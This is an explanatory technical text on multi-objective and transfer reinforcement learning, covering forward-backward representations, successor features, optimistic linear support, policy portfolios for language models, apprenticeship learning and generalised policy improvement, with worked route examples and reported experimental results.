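All these methods need a list of features. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) removes this requirement and lets an agent prepare for rewards that nobody has specified yet. It returns to predicting visits, this time to state-action pairs. If the matrix M holds the expected discounted visits from each pair to every pair, and the vector r lists the reward of each pair, then Q = Mr for any reward.

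Since M is far too large to store and differs between policies, they approximate it with two neural networks, each of which outputs a list of d numbers:

M(s, a, s′, a′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′, a′) × ρ(s′, a′).

Here ρ is how often a pair occurs in the training data. The forward network F describes where the agent is heading, and the backward network B describes how it can reach a given pair. The code z, also a list of d numbers, selects a policy, which always takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z.

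When a reward finally arrives, the agent computes

z = average of r(s′, a′) × B(s′, a′) over the training data.

Substituting the approximation into Q = Mr gives Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z)·z. The policy selected by z therefore takes the action with the highest value under its own Q in every state, which makes it optimal. So if the two networks are exact, a single average gives the best policy for any reward. F corresponds to ψ, B to the features, and z roughly to the weights, but training also learns the features.

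Training requires no rewards. The agent records steps in the environment, draws random values of z, and adjusts F and B by temporal differences until they predict future visits correctly. Touati and Ollivier tested the method in mazes, on a simulated robotic arm and in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. With d large enough, the agent reached given targets about as reliably as agents trained specifically for that. It also handled tasks that those agents could not take on after training, such as avoiding forbidden areas or going to the nearer of two targets. To make the agent go to the nearer target, one adds the codes of the two targets. Adding their action values would not work, because the best action values for the combined reward are not a weighted sum of the separate ones.

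Exact networks need d to be at least the number of state-action pairs, which is infeasible in any large environment. With a smaller d, the method ignores any part of the reward that is unrelated to B, and it loses fine detail first. In a maze with d = 25, the agent often stopped right next to its target. The method could blur a penalty on one small dangerous spot in the same way. Touati and Ollivier proved that if the prediction error is at most ε on average, the policy loses at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward, which is 30ε times the largest reward when γ = 0.9.

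### Recent results with rewards given at test time

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, found two weaknesses in the method. When d is too small, the predicted action values for some rewards are always wrong by an arbitrarily large amount. Training is also circular, because F determines the policy and the policy determines what F should predict, so the standard proof of convergence doesn't apply. In a test problem with three states and three actions, the networks had not reached a correct solution after 100,000 training steps.

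Their alternative, one-step forward-backward learning, predicts visits only for the policy that collected the data. This policy never changes, so the circularity disappears. On the same small problem, the errors fell below one in a million within 40,000 steps. Given a reward, the agent takes the actions with the highest values under the data-collecting policy. This is only one round of policy improvement, which may not be enough. If the data come from a vehicle that picks the three roads at the junction equally often, c scores (4 + 4 + 7)/3 = 5 at equal weights, the same as a and b, so the agent has no reason to go to the junction.

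Zheng and colleagues compared the methods on ten sets of simulated tasks, with the reward given only after training. The table shows average scores. Higher is better, and scores are comparable only within a row. TD-JEPA is a 2025 method that predicts learned summaries of future states. The last column shows the best score among four other methods in each row.

| Tasks | Forward-backward | TD-JEPA | One-step | Best of four others |
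|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 400 | 316 | 379 | 619 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 185 | 378 | 187 |
| Quadruped | 246 | 461 | 645 | 546 |
| Robot arm | 10 | 13 | 22 | 23 |
| Ant robot, large maze | 25 | 14 | 30 | 34 |
| Ant robot, maze with teleports | 16 | 4 | 11 | 29 |
| Moving a cube | 2 | 8 | 3 | 30 |
| Handling several objects | 6 | 6 | 8 | 19 |
| Moving a cube, from images | 12 | 13 | 14 | 11 |
| Handling several objects, from images | 13 | 11 | 16 | 4 |

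The one-step method beats the original in eight rows, but only the gains for the cheetah, the quadruped and the robot arm are large compared with the variation between training runs. No method does well everywhere. In the four maze and object tasks without images, the best scores come from methods that explicitly learn how far states are from a goal. The rewards there are zero except at the goal, and the researchers suspect this gives the one-step method too little information to learn from. They reimplemented every method because earlier papers had reported inconsistent scores on the same tasks. Better-tuned versions of the other methods might therefore score higher.

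Other work from 2026 changes what happens once the reward is known. With imperfect networks, the computed z may not select the best policy the agent has learned, so *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) adds a search for a better one. *ABI* (2026) learns reward-free predictions from unlabelled data and uses them to score short sequences of actions that other, frozen policies propose, instead of training a policy for each reward. This is close to the original use of successor features, which was to evaluate existing behaviour under a new reward.

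### When ψ is wrong

An error in ψ can stay hidden until the weights change. Suppose the estimate of ψ for c under policy A is (8, 3) instead of (8, 0). When only speed counts, c scores 8 against 10 for a, so the error goes unnoticed. At equal weights, c scores 5.5 and looks better than a. If there is no middle road, the vehicle drives to the junction and gets 4 instead of 5.

Some training methods make such errors more likely. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023) describes a loss for universal successor features that trains only the weighted sum ψ·z. For z = (1, 0), the loss does not constrain the safety entry. This is harmless as long as the agent evaluates each policy under that policy's own weighting, but it makes scores under other weightings unreliable. Borsa and colleagues use an update that corrects each entry separately.

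Barreto and colleagues proved that the multiplier of 20 at γ = 0.9 also applies here, so an error of ε in the action values can make the agent perform up to 20ε worse than the policy it started from.

A change in the environment can make ψ wrong even if it was perfect before. If the middle road closes after training, the universal network still predicts (7, 7) for c at z = (0.5, 0.5) and sends the vehicle to the junction, where it can now earn only 4. Adjusting w cannot fix this, because the outdated information is in ψ.

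In *Robust Successor Features*, Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) write the transition probabilities as a weighted sum of known patterns, with weights p, just as successor features write the reward as a weighted sum of features. They train a network that uses both p and the reward weights. They also extend the bound on the agent's loss to changed environments. One term in the bound depends on the stored policy whose training environment differs most from the current one, because any stored policy can determine the action. With γ = 0.9, this term multiplies the difference in transition probabilities by 1,800. Shifting half a percentage point of probability from one next state to another is then enough for the bound to guarantee nothing, because it allows a loss greater than the largest return any policy could earn.

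Their experiment used a 3 × 4 grid on which the agent sometimes slips sideways. They trained their network and an older one, a universal successor features approximator, on the same four combinations of slipperiness and step cost. They then tested the networks on 620 combinations, giving both the true weights each time. Their network chose the optimal action in 93.6% of states on average, and the older one in 86.7%. The older network was most accurate near the average slipperiness of its training environments, as if it had learned a single compromise environment.

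A version trained on varying slipperiness but only one step cost had the largest errors in its action values, about four times those of the full network. It still chose the optimal action in 91.3% of states. Large errors don't affect which action is chosen if they leave the ranking of the actions unchanged.

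## Which weightings to train on, and what random choice among policies adds

Successor features make it possible to evaluate any stored policy under any weighting, but the result depends on which policies are stored. Someone who can train only a few policies has to choose which weightings to train them on.

### Policies as points

Each policy's feature totals can serve as the coordinates of a point. In the route example, with speed on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical one, route a is at (10, 0), route b at (0, 10) and the middle road at (7, 7). A weighting is then a direction, and training on it finds the point farthest in that direction. With equal weights, all points on a line that slopes down from left to right at 45 degrees have the same score. If this line slides up and to the right, the last route it touches is the middle road.

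The convex hull of the points is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all of them. It contains every point and every average of points. A line sliding outwards leaves the hull at a corner, or along a whole edge when two corners tie. Training on weightings therefore finds only the corners of the hull and mixtures of tied corners, however many weightings one tries. With positive weights, it finds only those on the upper right. The fast road at (8, 0) is also a corner, but only a weighting that penalises both speed and safety would select it.

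This makes the problem smaller, because a set with a policy for each corner on the upper right contains an optimal policy for every weighting. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) calls such a set a convex coverage set. In the route example, the set has three policies. Two policies with the same totals are interchangeable, so the set needs only one of them. The totals also depend on where episodes start, so a set that is complete for one starting point may be incomplete for another.

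### Optimistic linear support

Optimistic linear support finds these corners without training on a whole grid of weightings. It first trains on each feature alone, then at corner weights, which are the weightings where the best stored policy changes. With two features, a corner weight is where two stored policies tie for best.

To check whether any weighting has a better policy than those already stored, it is enough to train at the weightings where stored policies tie for best. Between two neighbouring ties, one stored policy is the best, and its score follows a straight line as the weights change. The best achievable score is the highest of many such lines, so it can only bend upwards. The gap between it and the stored policy's score is therefore largest at one of the two ties. If training finds nothing better at either tie, there is nothing better in between. Cheng proved this in 1988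 for any number of features.

If there are several ties to check, the procedure starts with the one where the possible improvement is largest. It estimates this improvement by subtracting the best stored policy's score from the highest score that the results so far allow. In the route example, the first two runs show that no policy has more than 10 units of speed or 10 of safety. At equal weights, a policy could therefore score at most 10, while the best stored policy scores 5, so the possible improvement is 5.

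| Run | Weighting | Best stored score before | Best score found | New policy | New ties (speed weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | none | 10 | a, at (10, 0) | none |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 10 | b, at (0, 10) | 0.5 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.5) | 5 | 7 | middle road, at (7, 7) | 0.7 and 0.3 |
| 4 | (0.7, 0.3) | 7 | 7 | none | none |
| 5 | (0.3, 0.7) | 7 | 7 | none | none |

After the third run, a policy could still score up to 8.2 at each new tie, an improvement of up to 1.2. Someone willing to accept a loss of that size could stop there. The last two runs find nothing better, which proves that the three policies are enough. Without the middle road, the procedure would stop after three runs with only a and b.

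The number of runs grows with the number of policies in the coverage set plus the number of ties. The argument depends on every run finding the best policy for its weighting. If training can fall short by up to ε, so can the finished set.

### Combining the procedure with successor features

Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) used this procedure in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* to choose the training tasks for agents with successor features. They point out that research on successor features and on multiple objectives deals with the same problem, because each entry of ψ is the action value for one objective. Storing ψ with each policy lets the agent compare the policies' action values at every step (generalised policy improvement) instead of following one policy for the whole episode.

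With a complete coverage set, both methods are optimal for every weighting. With an incomplete set, comparing at every step loses no more than following the best stored policy, and at most

2/(1 − γ) × φ_max × D.

Here φ_max is the maximum length of the feature vector at any step, and D is the largest distance from any weighting to the nearest one used in training. The multiplier is again 20 when γ = 0.9, so the bound is informative only if every weighting is close to one used in training.

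In the first experiment, a submarine on a small grid collects treasure and loses a point for every unit of time. Comparing the action values of three trained policies at every step was enough to reproduce every policy in the coverage set. In another experiment, a simulated arm reaches for four targets, and neural networks estimate ψ. The procedure solved this problem after five training runs, while training on random weightings had not matched it after fifteen. Comparing action values at every step clearly helped during the first five runs and made less difference after that, as expected once the set is nearly complete.

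Alegre and colleagues also tested the arm on weightings that changed without warning every 10,000 steps. An ordinary agent, which had to relearn its action values after each change, struggled to keep up. The agent with the stored policies did at least as well as all the others throughout. However, these problems have two to four features, and training runs in them take little compute.

### Small portfolios of language models

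For language models, each run is expensive and the objective usually includes a KL penalty. The penalty is a fixed number for any one policy, so that policy's score still follows a straight line as the weights change. But the optimal policy now shifts a little with almost every change in the weights, so a few policies cannot be exactly optimal everywhere. Kim and colleagues therefore look for a small set, which they call a portfolio, that is nearly optimal for every weighting. Their method, PALM, guarantees that for each weighting at least one policy in the portfolio scores at least

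(1 − ε) × the best achievable score − δ.

The developer chooses two tolerances, μ and α. For d rewards, Kim and colleagues prove that

ε ≤ 2μ,
δ ≤ 3dαR + 2μF,
number of policies ≤ d × (2 + (6/μ) × ln(1/α))^(d − 1).

R is the largest sum of the absolute values of any one policy's average rewards, and F is the largest KL penalty of any policy. With two rewards, no penalty, μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the portfolio loses at most 20% of the best score plus 6% of R, and contains at most 556 policies. With four rewards, the size limit rises to about 86 million. This guarantee is too loose to show that the method is practical, so the argument for using it depends on how few policies it needs in experiments.

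PALM starts with a grid that is finer near zero, because raising a weight from 0.05 to 0.1 doubles that reward's influence, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.55 changes little. For every grid point, it tracks the best score among the trained policies and an upper limit on what any policy could score. One way to get the limit is to use the upward-bending curve described earlier. Halfway between two trained weightings, the best achievable score is at most the average of the scores at the two ends. PALM skips grid points where the best score and the limit are close enough, and trains next at the point with the largest gap. At the end, it discards policies that the others make redundant.

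The table shows the largest portfolio for each task. The loss is the percentage by which the best policy in the portfolio falls short at the worst test weighting. The last two columns show portfolios of the same size with evenly spaced or random weightings.

| Task | Rewards | Grid points | Weightings tried | Policies kept | Loss, PALM | Loss, even spacing | Loss, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
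| Maths problems | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 | 2.3% | 4.5% | 6.4% |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 | 0.04% | 1.0% | 53% |
| Helpful assistant | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 | under 0.01% | 1.0% | 26% |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 | 6.8% | 14.6% | 41% |

In the HelpSteer row, a dozen training runs replace nearly 15,000. The comparison favours PALM somewhat, because PALM tries more weightings than it keeps, while the other portfolios keep every weighting they try. However, when Kim and colleagues replaced PALM's choice of weightings with an evenly spaced grid and kept the rest of the method, the grid version tried about as many weightings as PALM and generally did somewhat worse. The very small losses in the safety and helpful-assistant rows are relative to the best blend, not the best possible model, because the researchers blended the next-token predictions of existing models instead of training new ones.

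HelpSteer has 19 rewards. Kim and colleagues built the portfolio on four that overlapped little, then tested it on weightings of all 19, and the losses rose only moderately. The other 15 apparently measure little that the four do not.

They also give an example of why even spacing can waste policies. Asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, the model with weights (1, 0) answered that it depends on one's perspective, and the one with weights (0, 1) answered that it is not wrong. The answer at (0.5, 0.5) was almost the same as at (0, 1), with a few garbled words. At roughly (0.7, 0.3), which PALM had selected, the model answered that people generally consider it wrong. This is only one prompt, but it shows that an intermediate weighting can produce an answer that is not a compromise between the answers on either side of it.

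### Preparing for the worst-case weighting

Optimistic linear support selects the weighting with the largest possible improvement. Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward*, instead select the weighting for which the best score among the stored policies is lowest. Finding it is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software solves quickly. They train a policy on that weighting, add it to the set and repeat. They prove that the worst-case score rises with every policy added, and that when the procedure stops, no single additional policy could raise it further.

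Their weightings can be negative, which limits what any set of policies can achieve. Suppose exactly one of d features is active at each step, for example because every square on a grid has one type of object or none. A weighting that penalises all features equally then gives every policy the same score, so no set can have a worst-case score above −1/√d. On a small grid with five such features, the procedure reached this limit of about −0.45.

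Zahavy and colleagues also measured the average score over 500 random weightings, which the procedure is not designed to maximise. The procedure reached an average of 0.1 with four policies. Of the two alternatives, training on random weightings and training on one feature at a time, one needed seven policies and the other nine, but the paper does not make clear which. In simulated bodies with legs, the procedure's policies moved in visibly different ways, although no reward was given for variety.

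However, training only on the worst-case weighting can miss policies that are best for other weightings. Suppose a town has three routes with totals (10, 0), (7, 2) and (4, 3), and the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. Once the set contains the first and last routes, its lowest score is 3, at w = (0, 1). No route scores more than 3 there, so the procedure stops. It never trains the route at (7, 2), which is best for speed weights between 0.25 and 0.4. Optimistic linear support would test the tie at one third and find this route. Alegre and colleagues saw the same limitation in the submarine problem, where the worst-case method stopped learning new policies once it had solved the weighting with the lowest optimal score. In a version of the four-room world, the worst-case method was ahead for the first five runs and then stopped improving, while optimistic linear support kept improving.

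### Choosing a policy at random for each episode

An agent can also pick one of its stored policies at random at the start of an episode and follow it to the end. The expected feature totals are then the average of the policies' totals, weighted by the probability of picking each policy. In the route example, picking policy A or B with equal probability gives expected totals of (5, 5). The agent can achieve any expected totals in the convex hull of the stored policies' totals by changing the probabilities.

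Choosing randomly among policies has no advantage if the weighting is known, because a mixture's score is an average of the policies' scores and cannot exceed the best of them. At equal weights, any mixture of A and B scores 5, and adding a policy that scores less lowers the result. Random choice is useful when someone wants particular feature totals, or a balance that no single stored policy provides.

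Drawing a policy more than once can lower the agent's score. Take policy B and a policy M that goes to the junction and takes the middle road. A single fair draw between them gives totals of (3.5, 8.5). If the agent draws again at the junction, it will sometimes take the careful road, because B would take it there. The totals then become (1.75, 8.75), and the score at equal weights drops from 6 to 5.25.

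An agent can still get the same totals with random choices at each step if it accounts for how often each policy reaches each state. Only M ever reaches the junction, so the agent should always follow M there. Syed, Bowling and Schapire proved in 2008 that this works for any mixture, a result described in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019). In each state, the agent chooses an action with probability equal to the expected number of times the mixture takes that action there, divided by the expected number of times the mixture is in that state, with both counts discounted.

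### Matching an expert's feature totals

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used mixtures of policies to imitate an expert whose weights are unknown. In their example, good drivers can't say exactly how much they value speed against a safe distance, but they can demonstrate it. If a policy's feature totals are within a distance ε of the expert's, its return is within ε of the expert's for every weighting of length at most 1, so the agent doesn't need to know the right weights. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still teaches this as a practical way to avoid having to recover the expert's true reward.

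The algorithm works as follows.

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature totals.
2. Find the weighting under which the expert beats every stored policy by the largest margin.
3. If the margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, train a policy on that weighting, add it to the set and return to step 2.

Finally, the agent mixes the stored policies so that their average totals are as close as possible to the expert's.

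Suppose an expert in the route example takes route a on half of the trips and the middle road on the other half, for average totals of (8.5, 3.5). The algorithm starts with policy A, at (10, 0). The expert's advantage over A is greatest in the direction (−1.5, 3.5), and training on that weighting finds route b. The nearest mixture of a and b is at (7.5, 2.5), so the next direction is (1, 1), and training on it finds the middle road. The expert's totals are now inside the hull of the stored policies, and choosing between a and the middle road with a fair coin matches those totals exactly. The first weighting penalises speed although the expert likes speed, because the algorithm chooses weightings to find missing policies, and they need not resemble the expert's preferences.

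Abbeel and Ng proved that with k features between 0 and 1, the number of training runs is at most of the order of

k/((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k/((1 − γ)ε)).

This number does not depend on how many states the environment has, but halving the permitted error roughly quadruples it. The final mixture never needs more than k + 1 policies, because any point in a k-dimensional hull is a weighted average of at most k + 1 corners.

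Later work reduced the number of runs. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues showed that the algorithm is a form of the Frank-Wolfe method, a standard way to approach a target inside a convex shape by repeatedly moving towards one of its corners. A known variant of the method also removes weight from policies that no longer help. With this change, the number of runs grows only with log(1/ε), so reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about twice as many runs, instead of at least a hundred times as many.

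The original bound assumes that each run finds an optimal policy. *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (2025) gives a version for runs that fall short of optimal by up to ε_RL. This version replaces ε² with ε² − ε_RL, so the guarantee holds only for errors ε larger than √ε_RL. For example, if the training error ε_RL is 0.01, ε must be larger than 0.1.

Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm on a simulated highway. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including one that avoided collisions and one that hit as many cars as possible. The 15 features recorded the car's lane and its distance to the nearest car in that lane. The learned policies reproduced every style recognisably. In the careful style, the demonstrator spent 59.8% of the time in the right lane and the learned policy 60.4%, and both almost never collided. In the most aggressive style, the demonstrator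 spent 11.7% of the time colliding and the policy 13.3%, but the demonstrator spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the policy only 32%.

The researchers ran the algorithm for 30 rounds and picked one policy for each style by inspection, rather than using a mixture. The theory partly supports this, because at least one stored policy does nearly as well as the expert under the expert's true weights, but someone has to recognise which one. The experiment is good evidence for the way the algorithm chooses weightings, but little evidence of how a driver that chose randomly among the policies would behave.

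### What linear weights miss

Random choice also bears on the main objection to linear weights, that no weighting selects a middle road at (4, 4). In the picture, this point lies in a dent below the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). The 2014 survey describes a mine owner who can dig for either of two minerals, or for some of both at a site with smaller deposits. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies two groups of clients, even though no pair of prices makes it the best option.

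One reply is that the owner, or the vehicle, can do better by flipping a coin. A fair coin between routes a and b averages (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both features. Some mixture of corners likewise beats any point in a dent, because it lies above that point. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that once policies can act at random, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum. This requires all features to have the same discount factor. *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that most research takes this condition for granted. A convex coverage set is therefore useful even to people whose preferences are not linear, as Hayes and colleagues also note. They can use any mixture of its policies, but they have to choose the probabilities themselves. At equal weights, for example, a, b and all their mixtures score 5, so the weighting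 does not single out (5, 5).

However, the coin never produces a trip with totals of (5, 5), because each trip is either fast and unsafe or safe and slow. This is acceptable if the user cares about the average over many episodes, but may not be if they care about each one. *gTLO* (2022) distinguishes the two cases by the order of the calculation. In the first, one averages the totals and then judges the result. In the second, one judges each episode and then averages the judgements. The order makes no difference with a weighted sum, but it reverses which option is better for a user who judges totals by the lower of the two numbers.

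| Choice | Possible trips | Judge the average | Average the judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin between a and b | (10, 0) or (0, 10) | 5 | 0 |
| Middle road | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |

The mine owner can probably accept the coin flip, because minerals from different days add up, and over a year both groups of clients get more than the mixed site would have provided. The owner could also avoid chance by digging at the two sites on alternate days. But a passenger who takes one trip doesn't benefit from the safety of other people's trips, and the same applies to someone who asks a language model a single question. If the model is recklessly helpful half the time and refuses to answer the other half, its averages may be balanced even though each response is either reckless or a refusal.

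If each episode matters, the reward has to reflect that, which makes training harder. Suppose the first half of a trip earns (5, 0) and the second half earns (0, 5). The lower number is 0 in each half but 5 in the trip's total of (5, 5), so the agent cannot score the steps separately and add the results. It has to track what it has already earned, which makes the problem larger.

Shortcuts for choosing actions can fail badly when chance affects the outcome. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a small problem where the agent should first reach a minimum level on one objective, then save as much time as possible. The agent rules out actions whose average result is below the minimum and takes the fastest of the rest. Another available policy has an average outcome that Pareto-dominates the result.

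## Choosing the best stored policy at each step

An agent that picks one stored policy at the start of an episode keeps that policy's weaknesses until the end. With successor features, an agent can instead compare all its stored policies in every state. Barreto and colleagues introduced a rule for this in 2016, called generalised policy improvement (GPI). Researchers still use it, for example in *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

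### The rule

In each state s, given the weights w, the agent

1. computes ψᵢ(s, a)·w for every stored policy i and every available action a,
2. takes the action with the highest result, and
3. does the same again in the next state.

As a formula,

π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a)·w.

Each score assumes that the agent follows policy i from then on, but the agent compares all the policies again in the next state and can switch to a different one.

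*Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* (Barreto, Hou and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a commuter who wants good coffee, good food and a short trip to the office. The commuter knows three routes: one through café A, one through café B, and one that detours through a park before visiting both cafés. On a day when distance matters 50% more than coffee or food, the first route scores highest from home, so the commuter sets off for café A. There, the rest of the third route scores highest, so the commuter goes on to café B and then to the office. The resulting route visits both cafés without the detour, which none of the three known routes does.

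GPI scores every available action, so it can also choose one that no stored policy would take, such as the middle road at the junction in the route example.

### Why GPI does at least as well as every stored policy

If the action values are exact, GPI earns at least as much reward as the best stored policy, from every state and for every weighting. This guarantee extends Bellman's policy improvement theorem from one policy to several.

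To see why, suppose the agent takes some action a and arrives in state s′, where it could follow any stored policy i to the end. GPI picks the action with the highest score in s′. If the agent takes that action and then follows the policy that gave it that score, it earns at least as much as it would by following policy i from s′. One step of GPI therefore never lowers the return. The same argument applies in each later state, so the agent can use GPI at every step. With discounting, distant steps contribute less and less to the return, so the result also holds for an agent that uses GPI forever.

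In practice, the action values are estimates. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, Barreto and colleagues prove that

return of GPI ≥ return of the best stored policy − 2ε/(1 − γ).

The factor of 2 appears because the score of the chosen action can be ε too high while the score of the best action is ε too low. The agent can therefore lose up to 2ε at each step, so its total discounted loss is at most 2ε + 2εγ + 2εγ² + … = 2ε/(1 − γ).

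Ordinary policy improvement with a single policy has the same penalty. But ε is the largest error in any of the stored policies' values, so a larger set is more likely to contain a bad estimate. GPI always takes the highest score, so it tends to pick actions whose values are overestimated. Adding a policy can therefore make the agent worse when values are estimated, although it never weakens the guarantee when they are exact. To limit this problem, Barreto and colleagues kept correcting the successor features of whichever policy had supplied the highest score in their experiments.

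The guarantee also requires that the environment stay the same, but the reward does not have to be a weighted sum. The 2026 paper on full-gradient learning predicts how often each feature value will occur, as Reinke and Alameda-Pineda did, and then applies GPI to the resulting action values.

### How close GPI comes to the best possible policy

All the stored policies might be poor under the new weights, so doing at least as well as the best of them may not mean much. A second theorem from 2016 compares GPI with the optimal policy for the new weighting w. If the stored policies are optimal for the weightings w₁, w₂ and so on, GPI falls short of the optimum by at most

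2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε),

where φ_max is again the maximum length of the feature vector and minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ is the distance from w to the nearest trained weighting.

The proof starts with the policy trained on that nearest weighting. Suppose the rewards under the two weightings never differ by more than δ at any step. Switching between the weightings changes any policy's return, and the best achievable return, by at most δ/(1 − γ). The policy is optimal for the weighting it was trained on, so it is at most 2δ/(1 − γ) short of the optimum under the new one. GPI does at least as well as this policy, apart from the penalty for errors. δ is at most φ_max times the distance between the weightings.

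This theorem supports the intuition that an agent should do well on a task if it has practised a similar one. Barreto and colleagues suggest applying it by storing a new policy only when its weighting is farther than some threshold from the weightings of all stored policies.

But the theorem only puts an upper limit on the loss, which does not guarantee that GPI will be close to optimal. The limit depends only on the policy with the nearest weighting, so it does not reflect any gain from combining several policies. It can also be far too high. In the robotic arm experiment, where each weighting picks out a single target, any two weightings are √2, or about 1.41, apart. With γ = 0.9, the limit is at least 28 for every target that the agent did not train on. Rewards in that experiment were at most 1 per step, so no policy could earn more than 10 in total.

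The intermediate step of the proof is more useful here. If two targets are 0.1 apart, the distances to them from any point differ by at most 0.1, so δ is at most 0.1 and the loss is at most 2. The similarity of two tasks therefore depends on their rewards, and the distance between their weights can be a poor measure of it.

### GPI on the route example

When the weights are equal and only policies A and B are stored, GPI never reaches the junction. At the start, actions a and b each score 5, but c scores only 4 because neither policy would take the middle road after c. GPI therefore earns 5, while the best route would earn 7.

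This agrees with the theorem, because the best stored policy also earns 5. The commuter in the café example faces the same limit. Without the route through the park, the commuter would never visit café A and then café B, because no known route would connect them.

Training a policy on the weighting (0.5, 0.5) fixes the problem. This policy, M, goes to the junction and takes the middle road. With M in the set, c scores 7 at the start and GPI takes the best route.

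M is in fact enough without A and B, as the following scores at the start show.

| User's weights | a | b | c, then follow M | GPI takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 8 | 2 | 7 | a |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 5 | 5 | 7 | c |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 2 | 8 | 7 | b |

An agent that follows one policy for a whole episode needs all three policies in the coverage set. With GPI, M alone gives the best route for every weighting, because a and b each differ from M's route by one choice. A and B together are not enough, because the middle road differs from their routes by two choices. So which policies the agent stores can matter more than how many it stores.

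The vehicle could also find the middle road by learning the successor features of its own GPI policy, which takes that road at the junction. If it has a model of the environment, it can instead search several steps ahead before applying GPI. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes such an extension, which can outperform the whole set of stored policies even when the model is approximate. In the route example, searching one step past the junction would be enough.

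### Experiments in four rooms and with a robotic arm

Barreto and colleagues changed the task every 20,000 steps in their 2016 four-rooms experiment. Each time, they drew a new reward between −1 and 1 for each of the three classes of objects, while the reward for reaching the goal stayed at 1. The agent knew when the task had changed but not the new rewards, so it had to estimate the weights from the rewards it received. It also learned a new policy for each task and added it to the stored set.

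The main alternative, probabilistic policy reuse, also stores old policies. In each episode it picks one of them, favoring those that have scored well on the current task, and sometimes lets that policy choose the action. It has to try policies to learn which ones help, whereas GPI can compute their values as soon as it knows the weights. Over the 250 tasks, policy reuse earned less than half as much reward as GPI, but still about twice as much as learning each task from scratch. The researchers reported each method's best result from 27 settings for policy reuse and nine for their own method, so better tuning is unlikely to explain the gap.

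They also switched GPI off, so that the agent kept its successor features but used only those of the current task. This agent still started better than policy reuse, because the features carried over from the previous task gave it reasonable initial estimates, but later the two methods earned returns at about the same rate. Only the agent with GPI stayed ahead throughout, so most of its lasting advantage came from comparing several policies.

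With the robotic arm, the agent trained for 200,000 steps on each of four targets. It quickly became nearly optimal at each, and training on one target also improved its performance on all the others. The features recorded the distance to all 12 targets throughout training, so the experiment did not test completely unknown goals. But it shows that a few policies can be useful for many weightings when the features cover the relevant goals.

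*Hierarchical Successor Representation for Robust Transfer* (2026) compared GPI with another way to prepare for new tasks, improving how the agent describes its states. GPI with a simple description, one entry per state, adapted about as well as agents that had a better description but did not combine policies. GPI with the better description adapted better than either. The GPI agents had to know the true reward function, which is not a problem when a user sets the weights but can be when an agent has to discover them.

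### Experiments in a three-dimensional room

In the four rooms and the arm tasks, the agent gets a compact and complete description of its situation. The three-dimensional room in the 2018 experiment by Barreto and colleagues was much harder because the agent saw it only through a camera. The room contained five each of televisions, balls, hats and balloons. Whenever the agent picked up an object, another of the same type appeared somewhere else. Each episode lasted one minute. The agent learned four policies, one for each type of object, and then faced nine new tasks, some with only positive rewards, some with only negative rewards and some with both.

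GPI performed well on the new tasks almost immediately, since the agent only had to estimate four weights. Agents that learned a new policy for each task, either from scratch or starting from the network trained on the earlier tasks, needed many millions of steps to catch up. On some tasks they eventually did as well or better, which fits the theory, since GPI on a fixed set of policies is not guaranteed to reach the optimum.

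GPI also coped well with negative rewards, although no training task had included any. The successor features of a policy that collects balls include the hats it would pick up on the way. If hats now carry a penalty, GPI can choose an action that lets the agent reach balls while picking up fewer hats. In the 2020 article, Barreto and colleagues describe a similar result on a 10 × 10 grid. The agent had learned one policy for collecting coffee and one for collecting food, and it immediately did reasonably well at collecting coffee while avoiding food. An agent that learned this task from scratch was much worse at first but eventually performed better.

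An agent can also use GPI at first and learn a specialised policy along the way. In the 2018 experiment, this combination did better than every other method on almost all tasks. When all the rewards were positive, the agent soon relied almost entirely on its old policies and kept switching between them. In the tasks with negative rewards that the researchers examined, the new policy gradually took over. The old policies are apparently good enough when a task combines things they already do, but avoiding objects requires behaviour none of them has learned.

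### The option keyboard

GPI uses the same weights in every state. *Predictive representations* points out that this is a problem for tasks that call for approaching something at one time and avoiding it at another. The option keyboard lets the weights change from state to state. *The Option Keyboard* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2021) compares the stored policies to piano keys and a weighting to a chord. A second policy, called the player, learns which weighting to use in each state, and GPI then uses that weighting to choose actions.

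The player learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, except that its actions are weightings. In the 2021 version, it picks a weighting, and GPI acts on it until a stop action has the highest score. The player then picks again. Learning to choose weightings is often easier than learning every small movement, because one weighting can produce sensible behaviour for many steps.

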